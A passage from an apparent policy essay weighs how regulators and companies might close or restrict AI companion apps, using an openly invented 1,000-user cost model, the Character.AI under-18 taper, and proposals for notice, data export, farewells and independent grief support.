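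Reversibility mostly counts against closure. If Owen keeps Mara now, he can still leave next month, but if the company deletes Mara, he can't get it back. Dependence can also cause permanent harm, such as the loss of a job or, in the worst case, death.

It also matters who causes the harm. If the company designed Mara to keep Owen talking, it causes his late nights, whereas a regulator who orders a closure causes at least part of the grief. Many people think a government needs a stronger reason to cause a harm than to allow one. If they are right, a closure has to prevent clearly more harm than it causes.

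Finally, the person may have accepted the risk. Owen knows about the lost sleep and thinks Mara is worth it. He has hardly accepted the risk of closure, even if he once ticked a box saying the company could end the service. Munn and Weijers (2021) argue in *Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends* that companies should clearly state the risks of using their product as a friend. A user who had read such a statement would have accepted more of the risk, though the company would still owe them a decent ending.

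### New and existing users

A ban on new accounts would deprive Colin, who has never had a companion, of a possible benefit. Closure would deprive Owen of the same benefit and also break a bond. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* doesn't count a failure to benefit someone as a harm, so on its definition the ban wouldn't harm Colin. He might still spend the winter alone, and he deserves a reason for that, but his case still differs from Owen's. Doctors make a similar distinction with some sleeping pills. They may refuse to start a new patient on them but lower a long-term user's dose slowly.

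Existing users might also have more to gain from stopping. In the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while daily hours of use made no difference to the effect. The result may not hold for AI companions, but it is a reason to offer long-standing users help instead of simply exempting them.

A ban on new accounts also sets an arbitrary cutoff. Two equally lonely men with the same illness would be treated differently because one downloaded the app just before the ban and the other just after. The ban should at least start on the day the government announces it, or the company could advertise a last chance to join.

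### An example with 1,000 users

All the numbers in this example are invented. The unit is a bad week, meaning a week that dependence or grief spoils, and a good week cancels out a bad one. Among 1,000 existing users, over the coming year:

- 100 are dependent, and each will have 20 bad weeks if nothing changes.
- The other 900 each gain one good week from their companion.
- 100 would grieve severely after a sudden closure, for 8 bad weeks each. The rest would hardly mind.
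- 50 people are in both groups, dependent and severely bereaved. After a closure they find a substitute on another app, and their dependence costs them 10 more bad weeks. The other 50 dependent users recover at once.

Under gradual change, the company cuts back the companion's hours and its most compelling features in stages, and pays for a person to help each dependent user. Suppose this halves the harm from dependence, the grief, and the benefit to other users.

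| Policy | Dependence | Grief | Benefit to others | Total bad weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 × 20 = 2,000 | 0 | −900 | 1,100 |
| Immediate closure | 50 × 10 = 500 | 100 × 8 = 800 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Closure to new users only | 100 × 20 = 2,000 | 0 | −900 | 1,100 |
| Gradual change with individual support | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 100 × 4 = 400 | −450 | 950 |

Gradual change does best and immediate closure does worst. Closure to new users protects people who haven't joined, but it doesn't help existing users. If 1,000 of those people would have fared like the existing users, keeping them out prevents a net 1,100 bad weeks and breaks no bonds. On these numbers, a government should combine closure to new users with gradual change for existing ones.

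That advice depends on how common dependence is. If *d* users in every 1,000 are dependent, the net harm with no change is 20*d* − (1,000 − *d*). When *d* is under about 48, this is negative, so the app does more good than harm and keeping people out would make them worse off overall. Nobody has published a reliable figure for *d* for any companion app.

For gradual change to be better than doing nothing, the support must also reduce each dependent user's bad weeks from 20 to fewer than 11.5. No study has tested whether it can.

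### When the ranking changes

Two of the assumptions are especially doubtful: how badly people grieve, and how many of the dependent users are also among the most bereaved. Changing one at a time gives these totals for existing users, with the lowest in bold:

| Assumption | No change | Immediate closure | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above (8 weeks of grief, 50 people in both groups) | 1,100 | 1,300 | **950** |
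| Mild grief (half a week) | 1,100 | **550** | 575 |
| Very severe grief (16 weeks) | **1,100** | 2,100 | 1,350 |
| Nobody in both groups | 1,100 | **800** | 950 |
| All 100 in both groups | 1,100 | 1,800 | **950** |

If 50 people are in both groups, immediate closure is best when severe grief lasts less than one week, gradual change is best when it lasts between one and 11 weeks, and no change is best when it lasts longer. If severe grief lasts eight weeks, immediate closure is best only when fewer than 15 people are in both groups.

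The overlap between dependent and bereaved users matters because dependence can continue after a closure. If they are different people, closure frees the dependent at the expense of the bereaved, but if they are the same people, it hurts them and may not free them. A user quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* kept feeding old conversations into new copies of a lost companion, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Sewell Setzer became despondent when his mother took away his phone, which cut him off from his chatbot. After his death, she interpreted his state as a blend of withdrawal and grief.

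These cases show that the groups can overlap, but not by how much. Researchers could find out by measuring dependence as soon as a company announces a closure, then measuring grief in the same people afterwards.

### What the sum leaves out

A small difference in death rates could outweigh the other differences in these tables. Someone who dies at 20 might lose 60 years, or 3,120 weeks. One extra death per 20,000 users would therefore add 156 bad weeks per 1,000 users, enough to cancel the 150-week advantage of gradual change over no change. Nobody knows how many deaths any of these policies would cause or prevent, so the ranking could depend on an effect too rare for any existing study to detect.

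Adding up weeks also lets small gains to many people offset large losses to a few. If nothing changes, one good week for each of 900 people cancels nearly half of the harm to the 100 dependent users. A woman who has lost almost five months to an app could reasonably object that other people's pleasant weeks don't help her. A regulator who gave extra weight to the worst-off would find leaving things as they are less attractive, but would also have to give extra weight to the people who grieve most.

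The sum also leaves out respect for Owen's decision. It counts a bad week that he knowingly risks the same as one that somebody imposes on him. A regulator could add a penalty for every decision it overrides, but a large enough benefit would always outweigh the penalty, so Owen's authority over his private life could still be traded for other benefits.

It is better to limit who may use such a sum. A regulator choosing between rules for thousands of strangers has to consider totals, though it should give less weight to risks that informed adults have accepted. Owen's sister should not do the calculation for him. He has mental capacity, so he may keep Mara even if his sister could show that he would be better off without it.

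### Does this reward companies for attaching people quickly?

In the example, making no change became the best policy when severe grief rose from 8 weeks to 16. A company could exploit this by making millions of people fall deeply in love with its product before a law passes, then arguing that closure would be cruel. The argument would be stronger for a more manipulative product, so counting the harm of withdrawal would protect the worst companies.

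Ignoring the grief would be a poor solution, because users would suffer for what the company did to them. The government can instead make users' attachment unprofitable for the company. If it closes the app to new users, existing users can be spared the grief of losing it while the business shrinks. If a quarter of users left each year, roughly the rate among the users Zhang and colleagues reached again, about 420 of every 1,000 would remain after three years.

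The company should also pay for the transition, so that deeper attachment costs it more. If each severely attached user needed £300 of support (another invented figure), the company would pay £30,000 for 100 such users and £60,000 for 200. Munn and Weijers compare this responsibility to product stewardship laws, which make companies responsible for a product's environmental impact over its whole life. They would first let companies accept the responsibility voluntarily, but think legislation may be necessary if companies don't.

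Neither measure is enough alone. A company that can't recruit new customers may exploit its existing ones, so the rules should also forbid it to raise prices or put more pressure on users to stay. A duty to pay for support fails if the company goes bankrupt, and it would not have helped when the maker of the children's robot Moxie lost its funding. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that companies publish a closure plan at launch, and suggests insurance to keep the necessary servers running. A regulator could also require a deposit that grows with the number of regular users.

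### Notice and tapering

A company can judge much of the risk of a change before making it. *Disrupted Companionship* proposes four questions: whether the change cuts off part of the relationship, whether it directly affects an especially vulnerable group, whether users will understand what will change and when, and whether they will get practical help. Even a small change needs this check. Munn and Weijers report that when Replika moved some features behind a paywall in late 2020, many users found that their companion would no longer hug them. The company said it hadn't intended this.

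Advance notice has the best evidence of the measures for softening a loss, which comes from the experiment on warning people before a conversation with an AI ended. But losing a conversation in a study differs from losing a relationship of two years, and the experiment can't show how much notice people need. Hollis suggests a period such as 30 days before any substantial change to a companion's personality, far longer than users of Soulmate or Doubao had. Notice must also reach people. Users of the app Chai learned of some new limits only when they ran into them during a conversation. Leanne would need a notice in plain words that she could show to Priya, and someone with a poor memory would need it several times. A long notice period is wrong only for something immediately dangerous, such as a fault that makes a companion encourage suicide. In that case, the company should remove the fault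 and leave the rest of the companion unchanged.

Character.AI tapered access to open-ended chats for users under 18 in late 2025. On 29 October it announced that they would lose access by 25 November, Fortune (2025) reported. In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit in stages. KQED adds that the company consulted experts on teenagers' online safety and gave users lists of other forums and mental health resources. According to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*, teenagers would still be able to read their old chats. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that they also kept some features that don't involve open-ended chat.

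Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at Berkeley, supported the ban but told KQED that some children might feel as if a best friend had died. She asked California's public health department to warn parents to watch for signs of distress in the following weeks. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media preferred the time limits to an abrupt stop, but wanted a slower reduction and more help reaching clinicians. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), which praises the restrictions, reports that young users filled forums with panic and grief.

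Some users doubted that the restriction had to be so broad. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of what Reddit users wrote about teenagers' use of companions, found that some people accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing emotional and creative support. Because a narrower restriction would have taken less away from users, it would have needed less of a taper.

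Nobody seems to have compared these teenagers with a group who lost their companions overnight, so it is unclear whether the taper helped. The company also combined it with warnings and referrals, so even a good result wouldn't show which of them worked. The design was also weak because a two-hour limit halves the time of a teenager who chats for four hours a day, but changes nothing for one who chats for half an hour until the companion is removed completely. A better taper would start from each person's use. Someone on four hours a day might go down to three, then two, then one, with a fortnight at each stage, and an adult could choose the pace.

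### What users can keep

When Inflection turned its chatbot Pi towards business customers, it gave users a way to export their conversations. Moxie's maker released OpenMoxie, which was meant to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's servers. *Disrupted Companionship* found that practical help of this kind was associated with smaller rises in loneliness, though that finding doesn't show whether any single measure works. An export should include the persona, stored memories and chats, since users need all three to re-create a companion elsewhere. It should go only to the user, because a carer could learn a great deal about the user from it.

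Hollis would also let users stay on an older version of their companion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* similarly recommends "graceful obsolescence", which means that companies preserve a user's history with a companion through every upgrade and don't deliberately cripple old companions to sell new ones. Evidence that this reduces grief comes mostly from experiments with imagined updates. An older version may also contain the fault that led to the restriction. Often the company could keep Mara's voice and memories and remove only the hints that keep Owen up at night.

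Keeping things can prolong the pain, as it did for the user with the archive of old conversations. Another user in *"Death" of a Chatbot* managed to quit by setting strict rules, including no "one last message" and no replacement character. Companies should therefore offer an export without urging anyone to use it. They could also store the file for a year, so that a grieving user doesn't have to choose right away between taking it and losing it for good.

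A farewell might help some people. Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, died if children neglected them, which upset many children. In some later versions, a well-kept pet could find a partner and leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests giving AI companions similarly happy departures. *"Death" of a Chatbot* presents illustrative designs in which the companion describes the relationship as having a beginning, a middle and an end. The app then reviews the friendships the user has built with other people. The paper does not test whether these designs ease grief.

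In one of the designs, the companion proposes the ending to prevent overreliance. Owen would still have the companion withdrawn, though with kinder wording. If a closure is unavoidable, he should decide whether to have a farewell, and any farewell should contain no plea for help or offer of a paid upgrade.

### Support and appeal

Munn and Weijers want companies to tell users where to find grief support, as does Hollis. A link costs the company almost nothing, but it may lead to someone who finds grief over an AI companion funny. People who are struggling need someone to talk to who takes the loss seriously and can also help them fill their evenings. The company should pay for this support, but an independent service should provide it, and the company should never see what users say there. No trial has tested such support for people who lose an AI companion, although gradual change in the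 example depends on it.

Users also need a way to challenge the decision. An adult whom the software has mistaken for a child should get the companion back, and a user who is coping badly should be able to ask for a slower taper. Someone with the power to change the decision must hear the appeal. Until then, the company should suspend the companion without deleting it, because if Jay had already been deleted, Leanne could not get Jay back even if she won her appeal.
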